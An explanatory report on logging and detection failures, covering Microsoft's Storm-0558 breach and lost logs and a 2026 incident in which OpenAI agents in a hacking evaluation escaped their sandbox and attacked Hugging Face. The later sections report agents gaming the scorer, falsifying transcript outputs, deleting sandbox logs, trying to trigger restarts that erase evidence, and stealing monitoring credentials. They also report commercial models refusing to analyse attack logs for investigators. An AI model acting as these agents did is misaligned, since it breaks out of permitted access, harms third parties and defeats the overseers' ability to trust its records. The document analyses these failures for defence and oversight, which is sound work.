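In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It used the key to forge tokens, which a server accepts as proof that a user has signed in. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open the mailboxes of companies and governments as well.

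Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, when its security staff saw anomalies in access to its email on 15 June. The next day, a detection rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to messages in each mailbox. Staff had used this log to list the applications that opened the department's mailboxes and work out how each one normally behaved, and the rule flagged anything that departed from this baseline.

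The alerts weren't conclusive, because the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the alert as only moderately serious, but they investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday they had established that the intruders had accessed six accounts, including those of people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, and they later found seven more.

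Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June. The discovery gave it a much better signal than the department's rule. Any new token signed with the 2016 key was a forgery, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key.

### Victims without the log

MailItemsAccessed came only with Microsoft's premium audit product, which the State Department had through the more expensive G5 licence. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had bought anything similar. The licence alone wouldn't have been enough to catch the intrusion, because the log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail. The State Department had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like.

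The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft turned on the premium log for the department but couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft first dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June, but other logs later showed access as early as 6 June. The department received parts of those logs and a list of suspicious network addresses, which weren't enough for a complete assessment.

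Without the premium log, British investigators also couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. They spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft initially suggested that the intruders had stolen tokens from phones.

Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were usually kept for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's call was 17 May, so the published date may reflect how far back the logs went rather than when the intruders arrived.

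The biggest gap in the records concerns the theft of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer able to break its cryptography, but had no logs that could settle the question. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, and that Storm-0558 had reached the dump through an engineer's account in 2021. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it hadn't found any crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024.

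The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years after it expires. This is much longer than most logs need to be kept, but if the theft did happen in 2021, a log kept for one year would have been gone by the time the State Department raised the alarm.

### Microsoft's new logging offer

In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that standard customers would get the email-access log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft would also keep their audit logs for 180 days instead of 90. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been pressing for this for over a year, so the intrusion probably sped up a change already under discussion.

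Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reported that some of the promised logs would be delayed until 2024. In February 2024, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever their licence. Microsoft still keeps premium customers' logs for longer, with a default of one year and an option of up to ten.

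Most of the new logs are on by default, but two that record users' searches are not. Microsoft also warned that the extra entries could increase the data flowing into customers' SIEMs up to tenfold. Many customers would have to pay to store that data. In January, CISA (2025) published a guide to feeding the logs into two common SIEMs and searching them for intrusions. More customers can now write a rule like the State Department's, but they still need people to do this and to investigate the alerts.

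The Board wanted the free logs to include access to customers' data by the cloud provider itself. That wasn't among the additions Microsoft announced.

### Log entries lost in September 2024

On the night of 2 September 2024, Microsoft's log collection began to fail. Microsoft had changed its logging service to fix an unrelated limit, and the change exposed a bug in the monitoring agents, the small non-AI programs that collect log entries on each server and upload them to a central platform.

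Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's explanation. Parts of the upload component got stuck waiting for each other indefinitely, so some agents stopped sending log entries but kept collecting them and saving them in a local cache. Restarting an agent made it upload the cached entries, but if the cache had filled up, the agent had already overwritten the oldest ones, which can't be recovered.

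Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later, it began periodically restarting the agents or servers, a workaround that was only partly effective, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024). *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), by the security company Mitiga, lists the affected period for each service.

| Service | What it does | Incomplete logs in 2024 |
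|---|---|---|
| Entra | manages accounts and sign-ins | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | SIEM | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | collects logs and raises alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Trusted Signing | signs software | 8 to 27 September |
| Logic Apps | runs automated workflows | 8 to 20 September |
| Healthcare APIs | handles medical data | 7 to 20 September |
| Virtual Desktop | provides remote desktops | 14 to 29 September |
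| Power Platform | builds business applications | 9 to 19 September |

The losses in Entra were probably the most serious, because other security products rely on its sign-in records. Mitiga points out that an intruder who guessed a password during those weeks might have signed in without leaving an entry. A SIEM can't apply its rules to entries it never receives, so customers may have missed alerts, and anyone investigating later would lack the same records.

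Stewart first reported the loss in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* and wrote that there was no evidence of attacks stemming from it. This is only mildly reassuring, since some of the evidence would have been in the missing entries. Microsoft said that no security compromise had caused the fault, but that does not establish whether attackers took advantage of it.

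Microsoft also said it had informed all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified. This may be because Microsoft posted the details in a data privacy message, *Multiple Services* (2024), which only a customer's global administrator or a designated privacy reader could open. A company's security analysts may never have seen it.

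### Copilot's missing audit entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. Microsoft says its audit service automatically logs users' interactions with Copilot. In July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could give a user a file's contents without the audit log identifying the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential documents without a record of which ones.

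Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he reported the problem on 4 July and that Microsoft told him to expect a complete fix on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had used.

The dispute was about whether to tell customers. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. It argued that customers didn't need to do anything because it would update Copilot itself. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. A year earlier, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that cloud providers publish all their vulnerabilities, even those that customers don't have to patch.

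Korman has the better argument. Some customers needed to reconsider past investigations, even though they had nothing to install. A hospital that must account for every access to patients' files, or a company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no suspicious reads, had reason to want to know that the log could have been incomplete.

The fix applied only to new entries. In older records, a missing entry could mean either that Copilot never opened the file or that it opened the file without logging it. Korman found the problem by accident while testing something else, so ordinary users could also have triggered it unintentionally. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the flaw about a year earlier, which suggests that the logs were unreliable for a long time.

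Customers can also look for traces in users' mailboxes, where Microsoft saves Copilot conversations as compliance records. After the fix, these records included a list of the files Copilot had consulted. But Microsoft seems to have added that list only recently, so older records may not make up for the missing log entries.

### Why a hash chain would still have verified

A hash chain protects only the entries that go into it. Suppose an agent on one server had uploaded entries 1 to 400 when it stopped uploading in September 2024, and its cache kept only the latest 300 entries. If the agent had recorded 1,000 entries by the time somebody restarted it, it would upload entries 701 to 1,000, and entries 401 to 700 would be lost.

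If the central platform had built a hash chain from the entries as they arrived, it would have calculated

$$h_{701} = H(h_{400} \,\|\, e_{701})$$

and carried on from there. An auditor who recomputed the chain would have found every hash correct. Anchoring the log head with an outsider wouldn't have helped, because the entries were missing before the platform computed the head.

If the hash chain had started on the server, entry 701 would have contained the hash of entry 700, and the platform would have detected that entry 700 was missing. It therefore makes sense to hash entries as close as possible to the event. Even that wouldn't have helped with Copilot, because the software never created a proper record of the file access.

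### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Numbering the entries at the source is a simpler way to detect losses in transit. In the example, the platform would receive entry 701 straight after entry 400, which would show that 300 entries were missing. Numbers assigned by the central platform would not reveal the loss, because entry 701 would be numbered 401.

Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that never received a number, such as an unlogged file access by Copilot. They also can't reveal missing entries at the end of the log until a later entry arrives. If an agent sends entry 400 and then nothing, the agent may be broken, or there may be no new events to log.

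Heartbeats resolve that ambiguity. A heartbeat is an entry that a source sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, like the digests that CloudTrail delivers for quiet hours. If it includes the latest sequence number, the receiver can tell that the source is still running and how many entries should have arrived.

Heartbeats need to travel by the same route as the log entries. In 2024 only the upload component of Microsoft's agents failed, so a health signal sent by another route could have kept arriving while log entries were not being uploaded. Each source also needs its own heartbeat, since the customer would otherwise see only a dip in total volume. Mitiga advised customers to look for such dips in their SIEMs whether or not Microsoft had contacted them.

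In August 2026, Microsoft added a check of this type to one of its security products. *New Defender for Identity health issue for missing Windows events* (2026) describes an alert for when no events arrive from a domain controller, the type of server that manages a company's accounts. The alert appears to cover only a complete absence of events, so a server that sends half its events might not trigger it.

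A missing heartbeat may only be late. On 29 May 2026, a power problem at a Microsoft data centre delayed customers' sign-in logs. Abnormal Security searches those logs for hijacked accounts. Its status notice, *Account Takeover* (2026), reported that no data had been lost and that the company's detection would catch up. During the delay, its customers had no more protection than if the entries had been lost. A sensible rule would raise an alert after a short silence but wait longer before treating the entries as lost.

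### Planted test events

Another test is to perform an action that should be logged and then look for the entry. The harmless test file in the CloudTrail example works this way. Unlike a sequence number, this test can reveal that the software never logs a certain action.

CISA used a version of this method in 2023. It didn't have the stolen key, but it could create valid tokens of its own and retrieve email the same way the intruders had. CISA concluded from this that Storm-0558 couldn't have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed entries. Anyone with the log could therefore detect a similar intrusion in future.

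Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions it logs in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, performed actions from the list, and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four types of entry never appeared. They covered publishing an agent, sharing it with other users, and changing its authentication or conversation-logging settings, which are among the changes an AI company would most want to have on record.

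Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed the fix. When the researchers repeated the test in November, two of the four were missing again. By January 2026 one of those two sometimes appeared. In March Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog still found the logging inconsistent. A company that had tested only once, in October, would have concluded that its log was complete, so tests with planted events are worth repeating on a schedule and after every software update.

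The number of tests needed depends on how the log fails. If it loses entries at random, the arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of a training run. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss, a tester must plant 29 events if the log loses a tenth of its entries, and 299 if it loses a hundredth. A program can easily plant that many. If the software never logs one type of action, a single test of that type is enough.

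The Copilot flaw falls between these cases. Most requests produced the correct log entry, so an hourly test that repeated one ordinary request might never have found the flaw. Tests of an AI assistant have to vary the wording as well as the action, though they can't cover every possible wording.

### Comparing two logs

The most general test is to compare two logs of the same events and investigate anything that appears in only one. Neither has to be complete, but they should fail for different reasons.

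Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that a coding error stopped some of Entra's sign-in events from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that searches for suspicious activity. The gap lasted from 17 February to 17 November 2025. Entra's own log contained the events throughout, so a program that compared the two systems' daily sign-in counts could have found the mismatch within days, if the missing share was large enough to stand out from ordinary delays.

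Microsoft disclosed the gap on 16 March 2026, more than three months after deploying a fix, and told customers that they didn't need to act. Office 365 for IT Pros instead advises them to review any investigation that relied on the incomplete data. By the time of the disclosure, it may have been too late for a full review, because a customer that kept sign-in records for 180 days could go back only to 17 September, which covers two of the nine months. The product also uses past activity to determine what is normal, so the missing sign-ins may have distorted its later alerts.

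Two records are less independent than they seem if one is derived from the other. During the 2024 failure, Microsoft undercharged customers of its software-signing service because the missing log entries also reduced the recorded number of signatures. A customer who compared the bill with the log might have found no discrepancy.

If the two logs are independent, a company can estimate how many events both missed. Suppose a storage system records 900 reads of model weights, a network monitor records 800, and 720 appear in both. The network monitor recorded 720 of the storage system's 900 reads, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all reads, there were $800/0.8 = 1{,}000$ in total. The two logs together contain 980 different reads, so about 20 are in neither. This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, works for accidental losses but fails against a thief who deliberately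 avoids both logs.

Microsoft might also have detected Storm-0558 without any rule about mailboxes, by comparing the tokens presented to its servers with a record of the tokens it had issued. The servers accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. According to the Board, Google relies as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so it can check whether a token presented later is one of its own. This check would reject a forged token on first use, even if its signature were valid. The Board notes that the check doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in system, so those services would still need another way to detect a stolen key.

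## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's main problem in the summer of 2026 was how people responded to the alerts they had, whereas Microsoft's customers often lacked the log entries they needed to spot an intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious behaviour by OpenAI's own AI agents during a test. Staff investigated and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

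### From a test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that the company never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared package server called Artifactory.

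Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are probably impossible. From 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks left messages for one another on the package server and found a way through it to the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

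The recovered actions run from 9 to 13 July, and the agents were in Hugging Face's production systems from the 11th until the company cut them off on the 13th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test.

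Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer they expected to face worked. Hugging Face had only its own evidence, and concluded from it that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to compute the flags within hours of finding one another, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. A log of actions would hardly have revealed that the agents wanted to learn about the scorer, a motive that also explains their interest in falsifying records.

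### Three alerts at OpenAI

As early as late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board. In the meantime, OpenAI's monitoring raised the first two of three alerts.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they decided |
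|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | a scan for open network ports inside the research environment | ExploitGym agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines | the test could continue |
| 5 July | apparently the failure of the package server late on 4 July | an unauthorised account, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings | take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
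| 19 July | unusual requests concerning identities and permissions, linked to the package server | ExploitGym agents were behind the requests | stop ExploitGym |

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, which will set off security alerts, so the on-call staff who dismissed the port scan in June may have thought it was part of the test. A more serious event had occurred the previous evening, when agents obtained administrator access to the package server and created two administrator accounts. Responders reported finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, nine days later. A fixed rule that raised an alert for every new administrator account would have given the on-call staff a warning that was much harder to dismiss.

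On 5 July OpenAI quickly took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker about it. But the leaders in charge still didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, although on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a server problem and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

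The sensors worked, and people at the company who had looked at different alerts had the relevant information. A search for earlier alerts about the same server might have found the June investigation.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole intrusion at Hugging Face. Evidence was nonetheless accumulating in the package server's cache. The relevant part held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Around 1.2 million belonged to the message board, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the rest came from legitimate use. Even a simple count of new entries per hour might have exposed the agents.

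The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created another administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Such credentials may let an intruder send false events to a monitoring system, so later data from those sensors deserves less trust.

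### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account in its own evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI announced that it was responsible the next day, 21 July.

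The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had shared information then. Hugging Face may already have had the server's address but may not have recognised it as OpenAI's. Two companies that suspect they have a common problem can exchange server addresses, account names and hashes of the stolen credentials. Access tokens are long random strings, so each side can compare the hashes without revealing the tokens.

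### Why Hugging Face's alert stayed too low

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its alerts, much as in the systems that Tsegai and colleagues tested. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with finding the intrusion. The model separated likely signals from routine activity, and a combination of several signals, rather than any one event, pointed to a compromise.

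The company's technical timeline, published in late July, is more critical. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the security system produced signals, including the SIEM and the sensors that monitor running programs. But nothing correlated those signals during the attack, and the alert's severity didn't rise as it should have. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came too late.

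Each detection rule usually has its own severity rating. Several events that each have an innocent explanation can be urgent in combination, as with the Sunday download in the CloudTrail example, but a person or program has to connect them and raise the rating. Otherwise the SIEM holds only low-priority alerts, which may not wake anyone.

The timing and volume of the attack made it harder to detect. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every 11 seconds. Most of the agents' attempts failed. In extracts reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explains that thousands of failures hid the successful path. The agents also sent their commands through well-known public web services, so a filter that blocks disreputable sites would have helped little.

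Waiting to correlate more events can make detection more certain, but it also gives the intruder more time to work. Likewise, the scores that Uetz and colleagues tested ranked alerts much better in hindsight than as they arrived.

Hugging Face has since arranged for high-severity signals to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This is a sensible fix for slow paging, but it doesn't help if the system still rates the alert too low to page anyone.

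### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

| Date in July | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 | 1,135 | reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | entering and spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 | 3,892 | using stolen credentials on the internal network |
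| 13 | 1,130 | copying data, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

The well-known total therefore overstates what happened inside Hugging Face, because nearly 5,000 of the actions date from before 11 July.

The source of these records matters more than their number. The agents had taken over a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base. In a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base while stopping the intrusion. Much of the reconstruction therefore rests on logs from a machine that the intruder controlled. Such logs could omit actions or include false ones, and the investigators had to separate real damage from decoys.

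They dealt with this by checking the actions against Hugging Face's own platform logs. To invent an event, the agents would have had to falsify those logs too. The evidence is weaker for actions that left no trace on Hugging Face's side, and the total excludes actions missing from both sets of logs.

The logs were also poor evidence of how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent, whereas Wijk and colleagues traced about 700. The agents shared a base and credentials, which probably made them look like one intruder to Hugging Face. OpenAI had a similar problem because many of its sandboxes used the same credential for the package server. The server's log could record the credential but not which agent had used it.

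#### The secrets a simple search missed

Before Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, it needed to know which ones the agents had taken. A simple search of the logs missed most of them because the agents had compressed the stolen data, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces, which left passwords and tokens unrecognizable. When the investigators recovered the key and reversed the process, they found four times as many exposed secrets as the simple search had.

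An intact and complete log would have given the same result, because the log already contained the secrets that the first search missed. If Hugging Face had trusted that search, it might have left three quarters of the exposed credentials in use. It makes more sense to replace every secret that a compromised machine could read, even if the log shows no evidence of theft. Hugging Face began a broader replacement of this kind as a precaution.

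#### The models that refused to help

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so the company used language models. It first tried leading commercial models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands for analysis from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. The model helped decode the hidden data and build the timeline, and the company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems again. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

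Fast analysis can still be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues also relied on language models, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, which the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The match between Hugging Face's findings and its platform logs gives some protection against invented events, but less against missed ones.

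#### Comparing the published files

The agents had gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, and millions of people download the company's software. Hugging Face therefore compared the digests (hashes of the contents) of its published packages and container images with the expected values, and all of them matched. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

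This is good evidence that nobody swapped a published file, if the agents couldn't also change the list of expected digests. Like a model's signature, it wouldn't reveal malicious code that entered before the company built the file, so the company had to check its source code separately.

noze reports that this second check found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI's account is slightly different. In it, agents changed a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which started an automatic test, but the proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything became part of the product. The accounts probably differ because Hugging Face was describing lasting changes. An inspection of the branches that exist today can't find a deleted one, whereas a log of every branch ever created could.

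### A trusted name for the wrong image

OpenAI found a related problem on its own package server. The server keeps copies of container images so that machines don't have to fetch them from the internet each time. From 9 July, agents stored their own image in this cache under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, another security test. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version and run it.

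Digests are meant to prevent this. A digest is computed from the file itself, while an image's name is only a label that the cache maps to a file. Suppose OpenAI's test software had requested the image with digest 4b7e… and the cache had sent the agents' image, with digest d019…. The machine could hash the file it received, detect the mismatch and block it from starting.

The expected digest has to come from somewhere other than the cache. A program that looks up the current digest on the compromised server will accept the wrong image as verified. Requesting images by digest also delays security updates until somebody approves a new digest.

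OpenAI confirmed that the agents had swapped the image but found no evidence that any machine had downloaded or run the replacement. The strength of this finding depends on which records OpenAI searched. Agents had administrator access to the package server from 13 July, so a download list stored only on that server would be weak evidence. Records from the machines that might have run the image would be much stronger evidence.

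### False outputs in the transcripts

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, with its reasoning, the commands it issued and the output it received. At least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained outputs that an agent had deliberately falsified.

The agents had found a way to interfere with the software that carried out their commands. An agent could run one command while the transcript recorded a different one, followed by the output of the command that actually ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents intended to use this method to fake an honest solution.

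All the false outputs the researchers found were small, obvious experiments like this one. The share of affected transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the automated search missed some known cases. Subtle falsifications would have been harder to find, but the researchers argue that if the agents had become capable of them, they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill as well.

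Hash chains, signatures and anchoring would not have exposed these entries, which were false from the start, like the training figures sealed by a provider in Xia and colleagues' work. The transcripts correctly record what the model read, including the word "SPOOFTEST", but misrepresent what the computer did.

The remedy is again a second record that the agent can't control, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment. If the transcript shows the agent running a harmless test while the sandbox's host machine records a connection to another server, one of the two records is wrong.

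The transcript also exposed the falsification, because the agents had to set it up with visible commands and discussed it openly in their written reasoning. They didn't seem interested in falsifying that reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. It would be unwise to rely on future agents making the same assumption.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict the finding. It states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the software had recorded it. Otherwise the claim is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false outputs, since a grader that relied on one of them would have used false information.

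### Logs within the agents' reach

Some agents also edited or deleted action logs inside their own sandboxes to remove evidence that they had seen a flag too early. But OpenAI's transcripts didn't come from those logs, and some agents' reasoning shows they knew this. A few tried anyway in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues didn't see any agent alter the separate source of the transcripts.

Separate storage therefore protected existing transcript entries from change during the period examined. If OpenAI had built its transcripts from the files in each sandbox, the agents could have deleted the evidence with an ordinary command. Separate storage couldn't, however, stop an agent from putting false output into new entries.

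The protection did not cover sandbox restarts, which returned the agent to an earlier state and deleted the most recent part of its transcript. Some agents tried to cause restarts for this reason. The researchers had seen no attempt succeed by 13 July, but they acknowledge that a successful one might have erased its own evidence. An append-only record would have kept the old entries and added a new one for the restart.

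Separation also works only while the intruder can't reach the second system. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the package server, and OpenAI copied the message board for the researchers a day later. Agents could have deleted messages in between. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of the message board with an outsider every hour, the researchers could have checked the copy for changes.

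They did test how complete the transcripts were by comparing two records, as described for Microsoft's logs. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The results suggest that the transcripts contain slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The margin of error is about six percentage points, and the test can't count messages deleted from the board.

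The transcripts also lacked a more basic field, the time of each action. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct all the action times within the limits on time and computing. The researchers had to estimate them, using exact times for 20 actions as a check. This omission is serious for an investigation that spans two companies' logs, and it is easy to avoid by recording the time when the software first writes each entry.

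### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI now requires them for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI also aims to have the system notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

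The last rule for staff is probably the most important change, because responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. On 19 July, the two limits together would have allowed an hour at most, so a pause would have begun by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

Under strict rules, every false alarm may now interrupt an expensive experiment, which gives staff a motive to declare alerts false quickly or ask for less sensitive monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls also add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, and that the company paused training for two weeks.

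OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise these behaviours. An agent that misbehaves in an unfamiliar way could be harder to catch.

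The estimate also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and many harmless runs in a hacking evaluation contain alarming language. A monitor that paged staff about 500 harmless agents as well as the right one might not have helped much.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and led responders to the message board, but the intrusion still happened. The new monitoring would have prevented it only if the people it paged had also stopped the test.

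### Who has checked OpenAI's account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, so they didn't assess the decisions after the three alerts or the estimate of an extra day's warning. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

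The researchers also had to work with data that OpenAI selected. They could ask for more, and OpenAI twice invited them back to examine larger sets, but they couldn't search its systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting such reviews, but they stand by their conclusions.

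The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the intrusion. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have. A model from another company would have been more independent. Hugging Face got that advantage by accident when the commercial models refused to help.

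Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, that the company didn't know about the breach for a week, and that it hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The security expert Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and suggests that a similar attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

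Outsiders may yet see more of the records. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. An investigator with legal powers can ask about the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, which the invited researchers couldn't assess.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would make it much harder for a company to choose which parts of an incident the public can examine. Companies would first have to remove stolen credentials, some of which a simple search would miss. They would also need to publish matching records from outside the agents' sandboxes so readers could tell which outputs were real.

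## What security standards and the EU AI Act require

OpenAI set its 30-minute targets for itself. The main standards and laws on logging set no comparable deadline for reading an alert, and they differ widely on what to record, how to protect it and how long to keep it.

Two of the documents, from RAND and the SL5 Task Force, are voluntary and concern the theft of model weights. A third binds US federal agencies, whether or not they use AI. The fourth, the EU AI Act, binds companies that sell or use certain AI systems in the European Union.

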